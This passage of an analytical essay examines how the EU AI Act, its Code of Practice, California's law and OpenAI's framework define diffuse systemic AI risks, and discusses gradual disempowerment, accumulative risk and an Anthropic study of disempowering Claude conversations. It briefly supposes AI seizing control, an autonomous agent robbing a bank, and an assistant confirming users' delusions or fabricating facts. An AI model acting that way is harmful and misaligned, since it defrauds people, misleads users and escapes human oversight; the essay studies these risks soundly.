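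A definition tied to the most advanced models also fits slow harms badly because newer models keep overtaking older ones. A benefits office might use one model for ten years while its staff gradually forget how to check decisions. The model could be among the most advanced in its first year and far behind by its third. Hacker and colleagues object that a model can lose its systemic status this way even though its risks and uses haven't changed. They would separate the definition of systemic risk from the decision about whom to regulate, so that the law could recognise that older models pose systemic risks and still impose duties only on the largest developers. This is a sensible fix because it would describe the harm accurately without adding to small companies' paperwork.

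EU lawmakers have already dealt separately with one harm from less advanced models. Hacker and colleagues mention image models that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, bans AI systems intended to make such pictures of real people without their consent, as well as systems that foreseeably make them and lack adequate safeguards. But each picture has an identifiable victim, so the harm is much easier to write a rule about than a gradual loss of skill.

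The reference to the Union market causes a smaller problem. Biased hiring software has an obvious economic effect, because employers miss good candidates, but a loss of trust in elections might have very little. Hacker and colleagues argue for a broad reading in which fundamental rights are part of the market's legal framework. They also want lawmakers to delete the market requirement.

### The older meaning in finance

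Economists and bank regulators used "systemic risk" long before the AI Act, usually for the danger that a whole financial system will break down. Hacker and colleagues quote one definition, by the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz, in which an event sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions. For example, Bank A collapses and can't repay €50 million to Bank B. Bank B has only €40 million of capital to absorb the loss, so it collapses too and can't repay Bank C.

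The AI Act's "propagation" can work differently. Suppose 400 employers use hiring tools built on one model, and the model marks down applicants with foreign names. Unlike with the banks, no employer's mistake causes another's, but all 400 inherit the same fault. The Act's definition can cover this case and doesn't require a triggering event, so it is wider than Schwarcz's. The definition works less well when a harm has many independent causes. If a thousand benefits offices, each using different software, stop checking its decisions, no single fault has passed down a value chain.

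Hacker and colleagues also collected seven definitions of systemic risk from fields including finance, climate research and nuclear safety. They found four recurring features: the harm is large, it may be irreversible, it spreads in ways that are hard to predict, and it can exceed the sum of the harms to individuals. They call this last kind of harm "collective", whereas Smuha calls it "societal" and uses "collective" for the sum of individual harms. In their example, ChatGPT falsely linked a Norwegian man to child murder, which was a serious harm to him but not a systemic one. If false answers became so common that people stopped trusting information in general, including evidence in court, the harm would be collective.

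The AI Act doesn't make this distinction. It lists harm to society as a whole alongside harm to public health, which a company can assess by adding up the harm to individual patients. Both kinds of diffuse harm can therefore qualify, but a company may find it easier to look only for the kind it can add up.

The definition also doesn't separate fast risks from slow ones. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses "systemic" for both a sudden blackout in an electricity grid run by AI and the slow polarisation of society through social media. A company would need very different evidence for each, and the Act leaves it to other documents to specify that evidence.

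### What companies must assess and what they must consider

The main such document is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts appointed by the European Commission finished in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to models with systemic risk. For each systemic risk a company identifies, it must:

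1. write scenarios in which the risk leads to harm
2. test the model and gather other evidence, such as incident records and expert interviews
3. estimate how likely and how severe the harm is
4. decide whether the risk is acceptable, and go ahead with the model only if it is.

CSET lists the four risks that companies must always take through this process: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

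The EU Code requires companies to assess some risks, such as cyberattacks, but only to consider others. They must list possible risks, using the Code's examples, such as damage to the environment, economic security, public mental health, privacy, non-discrimination and democratic processes, along with concentration of power. They then analyse each risk and decide whether it is systemic. If a company decides that concentration of power is systemic, it has nearly the same duties as for a cyberattack. But it could instead argue that power depends on a company's size and not on what its model can do, so the risk isn't "specific" to the model's capabilities. It would then have no further duties for that risk. A company can't use this argument to avoid assessing cyberattacks.

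The Code gives companies six characteristics to consider in this decision. A slow loss of human influence over institutions would have four of them, because it probably grows with models' abilities, grows with their reach, sets off other problems and is hard to reverse. It would lack the other two, because it doesn't happen quickly and isn't the work of a few people. The Code calls these characteristics "contributing" rather than essential, so a slow harm with many causes can still qualify, but a company that wanted to leave it out could cite the two missing characteristics.

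The European Commission's Code also requires companies to report serious incidents. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The rules are fairly flexible about diffuse harms. A company can give approximate dates, describe an affected group without naming anyone, and include data on patterns and near misses. But the deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved in an incident, so no deadline would ever apply to a ten-year decline in trust.

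### How much wider the research is

Academics include far more under systemic risk than the Code makes compulsory. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) uses the AI Act's definition. Its search for academic work on large-scale risks from AI found 1,781 documents, and it sorts the risks in a selected 86 of them into 13 categories. The table compares these categories with the final Code.

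| Treatment in the Code | Categories in the research |
|---|---|
| Compulsory, at least in part | Control, warfare, security, democracy, information |
| To consider | Discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, harms to non-humans, power |
| Not named | Failures of governance, irreversible social change |

Even in the first row, the two categories match only loosely. The research category for democracy includes the erosion of public trust in institutions, while the Code's compulsory risk is manipulation. A loss of trust caused by chatbots' unintentional errors would fit the research category but would not count as manipulation under the Code.

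Uuk and colleagues also list 50 sources of systemic risk, such as races between developers, people's tendency to trust machines too much, and the difficulty of noticing subtle or slow harm. They conclude that systemic risks are "usually not one-off incidents, but rather cumulative and aggregate effects", closer to climate change than to a sudden disaster. This fits poorly with the Code, which counts the speed of a harm as a reason to consider it systemic.

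But the 13 categories don't prove that the Code is too narrow. Uuk and colleagues recorded which risks academics describe and deliberately didn't judge how plausible they were. Their taxonomy is a first version based on a rapid review, and their search terms included "societal harm" and "structural risk", which would tend to find papers about slow social change. A regulator also needs to know which risks a developer can reduce. Academics can describe governance failures as a systemic risk, but a company can't do much about slow lawmaking by testing its model.

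### How discrimination lost its compulsory place

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made one more diffuse risk compulsory than the final Code does. It listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" alongside cyberattacks and weapons, and its examples included the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions. The final Code mentions non-discrimination only as one of the examples to consider. The treatment of other diffuse risks changed less, or in the opposite direction.

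| Diffuse risk | Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory, if illegal | To consider |
| Large-scale manipulation of the public | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Environmental damage | To consider | To consider |
| Concentration of power | Not named | To consider |
| Loss of human agency | To consider | Not named |
| Loss of trust | Not named | Not named |

Discrimination was therefore the only one of these risks that was compulsory in the first version of the Code but not in the second. The second version also added a mention of concentration of power and dropped the mention of loss of human agency, which is close to gradual disempowerment. A company could still add loss of human agency on its own initiative, under risks to "society as a whole".

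The change surprised people who considered discrimination central to the Act. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) grouped the Act's systemic risks into four categories in a summary for study participants, and one category was harmful bias and discrimination.

The change came out of a dispute over what "systemic risk" should mean. Hacker and colleagues report considerable tension during the negotiations. Some wanted the Code to concentrate on extreme dangers to society or human survival. Others wanted it to give equal weight to risks such as violations of fundamental rights, which are more likely to happen now and to affect many vulnerable people. Opponents objected that including these risks would bring more uncertainty and make companies' costs harder to calculate. Hacker and colleagues call the result a compromise, but they side with the wider view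 and consider the omission of fundamental rights from the compulsory list a significant gap.

The drafters' published criteria don't explain the change on their own. For the second draft, they looked for risks that international bodies already recognised, that model developers could assess, and that researchers had shown how to assess. They thought discrimination belonged on that list. The drafters were also simplifying the Code in general. The commitments for models with systemic risk fell from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and 10 in the final version, partly because some were merged.

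Another possible reason is that, in a statement published with the final Code, the drafters urged the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of AI capabilities. Discrimination fits that principle poorly because older models discriminate too. The statement doesn't mention discrimination, so this explanation is a guess. The evidence on whether advanced models discriminate more is also mixed. Hacker and colleagues cite research in which further training reduced some explicit biases in larger models, and a study of more than 50 models in which implicit bias seemed to increase with size. They argue that discrimination should count anyway because people use the most advanced models so widely.

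MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* objected that the draft left companies a lot of room to decide whether a case was serious enough, even for election interference, which was on the compulsory list.

Other EU laws cover some of what the Code leaves optional. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to fundamental rights, public debate, elections, public health and children, regardless of how advanced their technology is. If a large search engine adds a chatbot that spreads false claims about candidates, the company must consider the effect on elections. But this duty might not apply if the chatbot's developer offered it separately and it didn't qualify as a large platform or search engine.

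### California's single incident

California's law defines "catastrophic risk" mainly by whether a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. This threshold is far lower than OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For diffuse harms, the single-incident requirement matters more than the numbers because it excludes harm that adds up across many events.

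Suppose an AI agent breaks into a bank on its own and steals slightly more than $1 billion. In the same year, fraudsters use the same model to trick a million people out of $10,000 each.

| | One attack on a bank | A million small frauds |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | Just over $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Loss to each victim | Just over $1 billion | $10,000 |
| Meets California's damage threshold | Yes | Only if more than 100,000 of the frauds count as one incident |
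| Could be systemic under the EU's definition | Yes, if specific to advanced models | Yes, if specific to advanced models |

The frauds cost ten times as much, and $10,000 is a serious loss for most people, so the total isn't made up of trivial harms. Whether the frauds meet California's threshold depends on who committed them. If one gang ran an automated campaign against all million victims, a court might treat it as a single incident, much as the AI Incident Database can record a whole disinformation campaign as one entry. If 5,000 unconnected fraudsters tricked 200 people each, every fraudster would have taken $2 million, far below the threshold.

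The same rule applies to deaths, so a model whose bad medical advice contributed to 500 deaths in 500 different homes would not meet the threshold, although a model that helped cause an explosion that killed 51 people would. A stolen election would not meet it either, unless it led to deaths, injuries or property losses.

The rule helps developers by giving them a definite kind of disaster to prepare for, and they don't have to add up every misuse of their models to know whether they have reached the threshold. Other laws already punish fraud and bad medical products, but fraud law mostly deals with the fraudsters, one case at a time, and doesn't require a developer to assess how much its model has added to the total. A second threshold for the combined losses from similar incidents in one year would cover the million frauds, although regulators would have to estimate how many would have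 happened without AI.

### What the laws changed at OpenAI

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with both laws, so it is a useful test of their effects. The framework's four risk categories are the ones the EU's Code makes compulsory: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, so the Code seems to have brought at least part of it back. The framework has no category for the risks that companies need only consider under the Code, such as discrimination or concentration of power. OpenAI may have considered them and decided they weren't systemic, but the framework doesn't discuss them.

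Harmful manipulation is one of the four compulsory risks in the European Commission's Code, but OpenAI does not treat it like the other three. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It sets three levels of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and says it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm only for those three. The Code requires both the levels and the estimates for manipulation. A company may use something other than measurable levels for a risk it has identified itself, but not for a compulsory one. The published framework is only a summary, so the full version could contain more, but on the public evidence OpenAI has not yet met the Code's requirements.

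OpenAI argues that it can deal with many of these risks better by monitoring how people use a model than by testing it before release. The argument is good for risks that have small effects on many people, which a trial can easily miss. But monitoring works best against organised campaigns, and OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior". If millions of ordinary conversations gradually changed what people believed and nobody had planned it, the tests would probably miss the change and the definition probably wouldn't cover it.

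Whether OpenAI has to do more depends on enforcement. California's law took effect in January 2026 and, as passed, allows the state's attorney general to seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In the EU, the rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, and the Act's original timetable gave the Commission the power to fine their developers a year later. The Code's drafters doubted that the Commission had enough staff to enforce the rules. In 2025 they called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole, and warned that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. Those officials are also the only outsiders with a right under the Code to see a company's full framework, so they would have to notice if its section on manipulation was still empty.

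## Defining a harm by its mechanism: gradual disempowerment

The second draft of the EU's code of practice included loss of human agency, but the final version did not. A company that added it back would struggle to assess it, because no single event would show that the loss had happened. Another way to define such a harm is to describe the process that would cause it. In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) do this for what may be the most abstract risk from AI, a permanent loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. They call the process gradual disempowerment and contrast it with the abrupt takeovers that people who work on AI safety usually discuss.

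### Losing influence without a takeover

People influence institutions partly through deliberate choices, such as how to vote and what to buy, and partly because institutions need them. An employer must treat workers well enough that they keep turning up, and a government depends on taxpayers for money and on clerks and police officers to carry out its orders. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

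Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove it, in roughly five steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because they rely on human work and thought.
2. AI takes over more of that work. Organisations that keep using people fall behind competitors that don't, so even reluctant ones switch.
3. Each system then responds less to human interests, because it no longer needs people and they have less to bargain with.
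4. Losses in one system weaken people's defences in the others.
5. Eventually people can't reverse the change, because they no longer control anything they could use to reverse it.

People could lose economic influence without getting poorer. Suppose households receive 60 percent of an economy's output, and AI then raises output from 100 units to 300 while cutting their share to 20 percent. They can buy as much as before, since 20 percent of 300 is 60. But 80 percent of output now goes to somebody or something else, so businesses have much less reason to care what households want.

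Culture has also depended on people, because stories and customs spread only if people pass them on. A custom that badly harmed everyone who followed it would therefore tend to die out. That check gets weaker if AI writes and recommends most of what circulates. Similarly, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens productive and content. If it also uses AI for administration and policing, it has less reason to worry that its staff will refuse an order.

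The fourth step connects the separate worries into one argument. Voters might normally use the state to correct the economy, for example by taxing the owners of AI and sharing out the money. But if the state depends less on voters, while AI companies pay for more lobbying and shape more of what people read, voters will find it harder to get such a tax passed.

People in general could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, so making individual systems obedient would not be enough to prevent this.

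The evidence for gradual disempowerment is mostly historical. Governments that get most of their revenue from oil depend less on taxpayers, and many political scientists have argued that this makes them less accountable. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar from a state funded by AI. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one, so institutions that already work can survive a large income that doesn't come from citizens' wages. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, hospitals and army. No country has yet stopped depending on its citizens for both revenue and labor at once, which is the case the thesis concerns.

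Kulveit and colleagues present the outcome as a possibility, not a forecast, and treat measuring and preventing it as open research problems. They suggest indicators such as people's share of economic income compared with AI's, how much of the culture people consume comes from AI, and how heavily lawmakers and officials rely on AI. These would be useful, but they mostly measure the replacement of people (step 2), not the loss of responsiveness (step 3). A country whose officials used AI for everything would score badly even if its government followed voters' wishes more closely than before.

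### A slow build-up with a sudden end

A related idea appeared slightly earlier in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), which distinguishes two ways AI could lead to human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions that weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

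Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth, and fake material has made rational public debate almost impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

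The blackout in this scenario would qualify for the AI Incident Database, since it has a date, a place and an AI system that helped to cause it. But the entry would be misleading, because the same attack might have caused only brief disruption in a healthier society. Gradual disempowerment is even harder to record because it may never produce an event like the blackout.

| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk | Gradual disempowerment |
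|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | One extremely capable AI system | Many disruptions that make one another worse | Institutions need people less |
| Course | Sudden | Slow, then sudden | Possibly slow throughout |
| Event an investigator could record | The takeover | The trigger, such as a blackout | Perhaps none |

Kasirzadeh proposes central, international control of advanced AI development for decisive risks, and a network of monitoring bodies for accumulative ones. Each body would watch one sector and share its data, much as financial regulators do, so that somebody notices when disruptions approach a critical threshold. This could help with a problem in the UK's Chronic Risks Analysis, which spreads AI over several entries without naming anyone to monitor the combined risk. But Kasirzadeh leaves the level of the thresholds to later work, and without them the network's members could collect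 data but would not know when to raise the alarm.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both accounts for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is a bigger problem for the 2040 scenario. Building advanced AI takes chips, electricity and money from many countries, and a world of trade blocs, mass unemployment and unstable markets might not supply them, so the disruption could slow the technology that causes it. The objection is weaker against gradual disempowerment because the economy in that account can do very well without serving people's interests.

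### Seven dimensions and a causal chain

Another way to define a slow risk is to answer a fixed set of questions about it and then map the steps from cause to harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) does both for six risks. The table shows the seven dimensions and the answers for two of these risks: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a gradual loss of control.

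| Dimension | Question | Weapons | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to cause the harm? | Yes | No |
| Competency | Does the AI cause harm by succeeding or by failing? | By succeeding | Varies |
| Entity | Do humans, AI systems or both cause it? | Humans | Varies |
| Polarity | Is one agent responsible, or do several interact? | One | Several |
| Linearity | Is the route direct, or does it involve feedback? | Direct | Feedback |
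| Reach | Does the harm stay with those involved or spill over to others? | Stays | Stays |
| Order | Is it a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one? | Direct | Varies |

The questions about polarity and linearity improve on the MIT AI Risk Repository because they describe a slow risk by features it has, whereas the Repository's coders have to put many structural risks under "Other". The other questions are less reliable. In the summary of all six risks, Chin codes gradual loss of control as caused by competent AI and as a direct effect, but calls both variable in the detailed discussion. If one person can code the same risk in two ways in one paper, a team of coders would probably disagree more. The answer on reach is also odd, because somebody who has never used AI could lose influence over a government that relies on it.

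Chin describes the route to a harm in three stages taken from safety engineering: a hazard, an event and a consequence. For a biological weapon, the hazard is a capable model, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. For a gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general abilities, the event is that "AI displaces human labour", and the consequence is that people lose autonomy.

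That "event" might last thirty years, but Chin can call it one because the standard definition the paper uses includes any change in a set of circumstances, which is about as loose as the OECD's definition of an incident. For environmental harm, however, Chin writes that no single event triggers it.

The paper also mixes the two accounts of slow catastrophe. It defines gradual loss of control as Kasirzadeh does, with a critical event at the end, but bases its chain on gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require such an event. Its historical precedent is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off US share prices in under half an hour. The crash fits Kasirzadeh's accumulative account because the switch to automated trading had taken years. But prices recovered the same day, and a crash with a known date is a poor precedent for a loss of influence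 that nobody can date.

The chain is still useful for deciding where to intervene. Chin points out that intervening at the start would be hard because people want AI with general abilities, so most of the work has to come later, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their needs.

### One chain in full

Chin's three stages are too coarse to test. A longer chain could start with an ordinary change. Suppose a government pays private firms to run its benefits offices, and the firms replace junior officials with AI that decides claims.

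| Link | Can anyone observe it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Firms replace junior officials with AI | Yes | Contracts and staffing records |
| 2. Fewer people learn the work, so experienced officials become scarce | Yes, but late | Number of qualified senior staff |
| 3. Those who remain can't tell when the AI is wrong | Yes, with a test | Share of planted errors they catch |
| 4. Ministers no longer need staff to go along with a change of policy | Partly | Objections, refusals and leaks |
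| 5. Public opinion has less effect on policy | Partly, over many years | Comparison of polls with decisions |
| 6. The public can't get human officials back | Only if it tries | Result of the attempt |

The second link shows how delay hides a slow harm. Suppose the offices have 400 senior officials, 20 of whom leave each year, and the juniors already trained can fill the gaps for five years. An inspector would still count 400 senior officials five years after the firms stopped hiring juniors. There would be 300 after ten years and none after twenty-five. The government could break the chain at this link quite cheaply, for instance by training people on old cases.

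Testing the third link is also easy. An auditor could slip 100 wrong decisions into the officials' workload each year and count how many the officials catch. A fall from 80 to 40 would be a clear warning, and people could act on it without a theory about the future of humanity.

The fourth link matters most to the argument and is much harder to see. If a minister tells an official to reject valid claims, the official can refuse, work slowly or talk to a reporter. Software generally won't do any of these unless somebody designs it to. But if objections fall from 50 a year to five, it could be because nobody is left to object or because the policy has improved. To find out which, an investigator would have to look at the policies themselves.

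For the fifth, a researcher could check how often the government moved towards the majority's view across several hundred policy questions. A decline would be evidence, but a debt crisis or a change of governing party could also cause one. The best comparison would be with similar departments that kept their officials.

A chain like this makes the harm more definite, but it can also make it seem more likely than it is. If each of the last five links has a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the last link from the first is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. The thesis doesn't depend on benefits offices, though. Similar chains could run through courts, schools or newspapers. If there were ten such chains and they were independent, the chance that at least one would be completed is about 84 percent, but they wouldn't be independent, since they all need AI to be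 cheap and reliable enough to replace people.

### Would people notice and correct it?

People often notice when institutions stop serving them. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits affair, which is evidence that voters, courts and journalists can still punish a government for relying on a bad system.

The Dutch case is weaker evidence about slow change. The families knew that they had been harmed and could explain to a reporter what had happened. An applicant whose claim is decided correctly by software has nothing to complain about, even if offices are losing the people who could check its decisions. Supporters of the thesis can also reply that noticing the harm isn't enough to reverse it, because a country that brings officials back has to pay for them while its rivals don't, and the people who profit from the new arrangement will resist.

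Kasirzadeh answers a similar objection, that humanity has recovered from past collapses of civilisation, by arguing that today's world is much more connected. Covid-19 showed this when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. These connections might make a sudden collapse spread further than past ones, but they do little to show that people couldn't correct a slow loss of power. They might even help, because one country could learn from another's mistakes.

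Past automation seems to be a strong counterexample to the thesis, since machines took over most farm work and people moved into other jobs and became far richer. The usual reply is that those machines left plenty of work that only people could do, whereas the thesis concerns AI that can do nearly all of that work. We can't tell from history whether such AI will exist.

The household share example suggests a better reply. The objection relies on higher incomes, which show that people are better off but not that they have kept their influence. A more relevant test is whether people's political influence rises and falls with how much institutions need them. Voting rights spread during industrialisation, when factories and mass armies needed ordinary people, as the thesis would predict. But education and wealth were also rising, and they could explain the spread of voting rights too.

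### What would count against the thesis

Any thesis about slow, hidden change risks fitting whatever happens. A defender of gradual disempowerment could take falling wages as evidence that people are losing influence, and rising wages as evidence that they are too comfortable to notice the loss. If a government reversed an unpopular use of AI, the defender could call the reversal temporary. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that the accumulative model is too complex to be useful by arguing that complexity is an advantage because it encourages more detailed monitoring. This reply is incomplete, because monitoring helps only if someone has said in advance which results would count against the theory.

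The chain of benefits offices suggests evidence that would weaken the argument. Suppose that after fifteen years, policy follows public opinion as closely in departments that replaced nearly all their officials with AI as in departments that replaced few. That would count heavily against the third step, that systems respond less to people they no longer need. The evidence would be stronger still if the same held across countries and in areas besides government.

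Costly reversals would also count against the thesis. If voters in several countries that had come to rely on AI demanded human officials and got them, at real expense, the loss of influence would be less deep and less permanent than the thesis predicts. A reversal that saved money would be much weaker evidence. Well-behaved AI systems or a growing economy would also be weak evidence, because the thesis allows for both.

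Its supporters would also need to set a date. Without one, they can answer every year of good results by saying that the decline comes later. They could reasonably object that nobody knows how fast AI will spread. In that case, they could tie the prediction to adoption, for example by saying that influence should have fallen measurably by the time AI does half of an institution's work.

### Does slow adoption help?

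Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think institutions will have time to adapt. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They treat inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people and organisations to use them as separate stages, each with its own speed limits. The last stage is the slowest. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

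Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that its effects will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", and that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view. They expect people and organisations to stay mostly in control, and controlling AI to become a growing part of many jobs. Their general policy for both diffuse and catastrophic risks is resilience, which means preparing institutions to react quickly to effects that nobody predicted.

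Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But it argues that some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. The persuasion prediction matters more for gradual disempowerment, because people whom AI can persuade to act against their own interests are unlikely to correct a slow loss of influence.

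The two sides disagree less about speed than they seem to. Gradual disempowerment is slow by definition, so showing that AI spreads slowly doesn't refute it. In the benefits example, a parliament that reviewed the offices every five years would find 400 senior officials at the first review, 300 at the second and 200 at the third, so it would have two chances to act before half of them were gone. Slow change gives parliament those chances, but it also makes each review less alarming.

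Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about whether institutions stay responsive while they adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that people will keep many opportunities to shape the technology's effects. Kulveit and colleagues worry that adoption removes those opportunities one by one. A government that tested its officials with planted errors every year would be practising resilience in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense and collecting the evidence that Kulveit and colleagues need.

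Narayanan and Kapoor's view isn't easy to refute either. They describe it as "almost tautological" for anyone who shares their account of how technology affects society. They are responding by putting more effort into measuring the present. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields. But like OpenAI's tests, it would measure AI's abilities and wouldn't track what institutions have stopped doing.

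### A week of conversations with Claude

The most ambitious measurement so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), starts with individuals. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, and their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also helped write the paper on gradual disempowerment.

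They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts seldom show what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of disempowerment. For example, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot, tell a user whether their partner is a bad person, or write every message the user sends to that partner.

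A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually occurred, such as a user who sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me".

| What the study looked for | Share of conversations |
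|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements, or actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% each |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |

These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software, which made up around 40 percent of all use.

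Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. A model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the disempowering ones. This may be the study's most relevant result for gradual disempowerment, because it suggests how competition could push AI companies in a direction that users would later regret. But many users may want somebody else to decide, and not regret it.

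The ratings are less precise than the percentages suggest. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would pass it on all but the severe ones. Errors also matter more when a harm is rare. If the model wrongly rated just 0.05 percent of harmless conversations as severe, it would produce about 750 false alarms in 1.5 million conversations, equal to about two-thirds of the roughly 1,140 severe cases of distorted belief that the study reports. Sharma and colleagues warn readers not to treat their figures as high-precision estimates.

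On the other hand, the figures for actual harm are probably too low. The study examined each conversation separately, so it would miss a user who followed Claude's advice, regretted it and never came back to say so. Most of the users who adopted distorted beliefs expressed no regret.

Anthropic's own summary describes severe potential as a case where AI's role is so extensive that a person's judgement is "fundamentally compromised". The study's scale is broader, because it also rates a conversation as severe if the AI provides fabricated information, which could include an invented fact that the user checks and rejects.

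### Can conversations show a change in society?

For a society-wide change, the trend matters more than the rate in one week. Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations for long, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over that period, rising sharply around June 2025. This roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but the rise was gradual, and the researchers don't attribute it to any one cause.

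People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and their reasons for rating can change. Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 ratings concern technical failures and 50 concern troubling personal advice. If better models halve the technical failures, the troubling conversations rise from 5 percent of the ratings to about 9.5 percent, although their number hasn't changed. Sharma and colleagues found that the rates had also risen within the riskiest subjects, so a shift between subjects can't explain the whole increase. But users may also have grown more willing to talk about their problems, or more vulnerable users may have started giving ratings.

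Repeated random samples would fix much of this. With 1.5 million conversations, a researcher could easily detect a rise from 0.076 to 0.09 percent. The study's prompts are public, so other companies could apply the same definitions to their own assistants. Volunteers could also let researchers follow their conversations for several years.

Even perfect data of this kind would miss most of what Kulveit and colleagues describe, because Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment excludes it. They count people as empowered if they see their situation accurately and act on their own values within it, even if they can't change it. Under this definition, a citizen who knows that the government ignores her and writes a sincere letter of protest that nobody reads isn't situationally disempowered. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that gradual disempowerment is a more permanent and structural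 condition. They also don't count losing a skill as disempowering unless people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values. They compare losing other skills to losing the ability to navigate by the stars after getting GPS.

They suggest a link between the two. Before AI competes with people directly, people who use AI will compete with people who don't. If AI users work faster but their output reflects their values less well, more and more of the economy and culture could drift away from what people want. This is plausible, but the study of conversations doesn't test it. Researchers could do so by comparing what the same people write with and without AI.

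The benefits offices show the gap most clearly. Their software would decide claims without any consumer chatting to Claude, so the sample would include none of its decisions. If an official asked Claude about a case and got a correct answer, the study would rate the conversation "none". Each of a million such conversations would get the same rating, even if the officials had by then forgotten how to decide claims themselves.

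## One harm in every framework: fewer first jobs for young workers

In the benefits offices, the loss of skill began when private firms stopped hiring junior officials. Employers in other industries may be doing something similar, because AI can now handle much of the routine work they used to give beginners. This could do lasting damage, since people who start work when jobs are scarce often earn less for years afterwards. The harm would also be very diffuse, because an employer who never advertises a junior post hasn't dismissed anyone, and no applicant can show that she would have got the job.

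Unlike most diffuse harms, a drop in first jobs for young workers shows up in records that governments and companies already keep. Economists have used these records to find such a drop in some countries, but they can't yet say how much of it is due to AI.

### What the studies found

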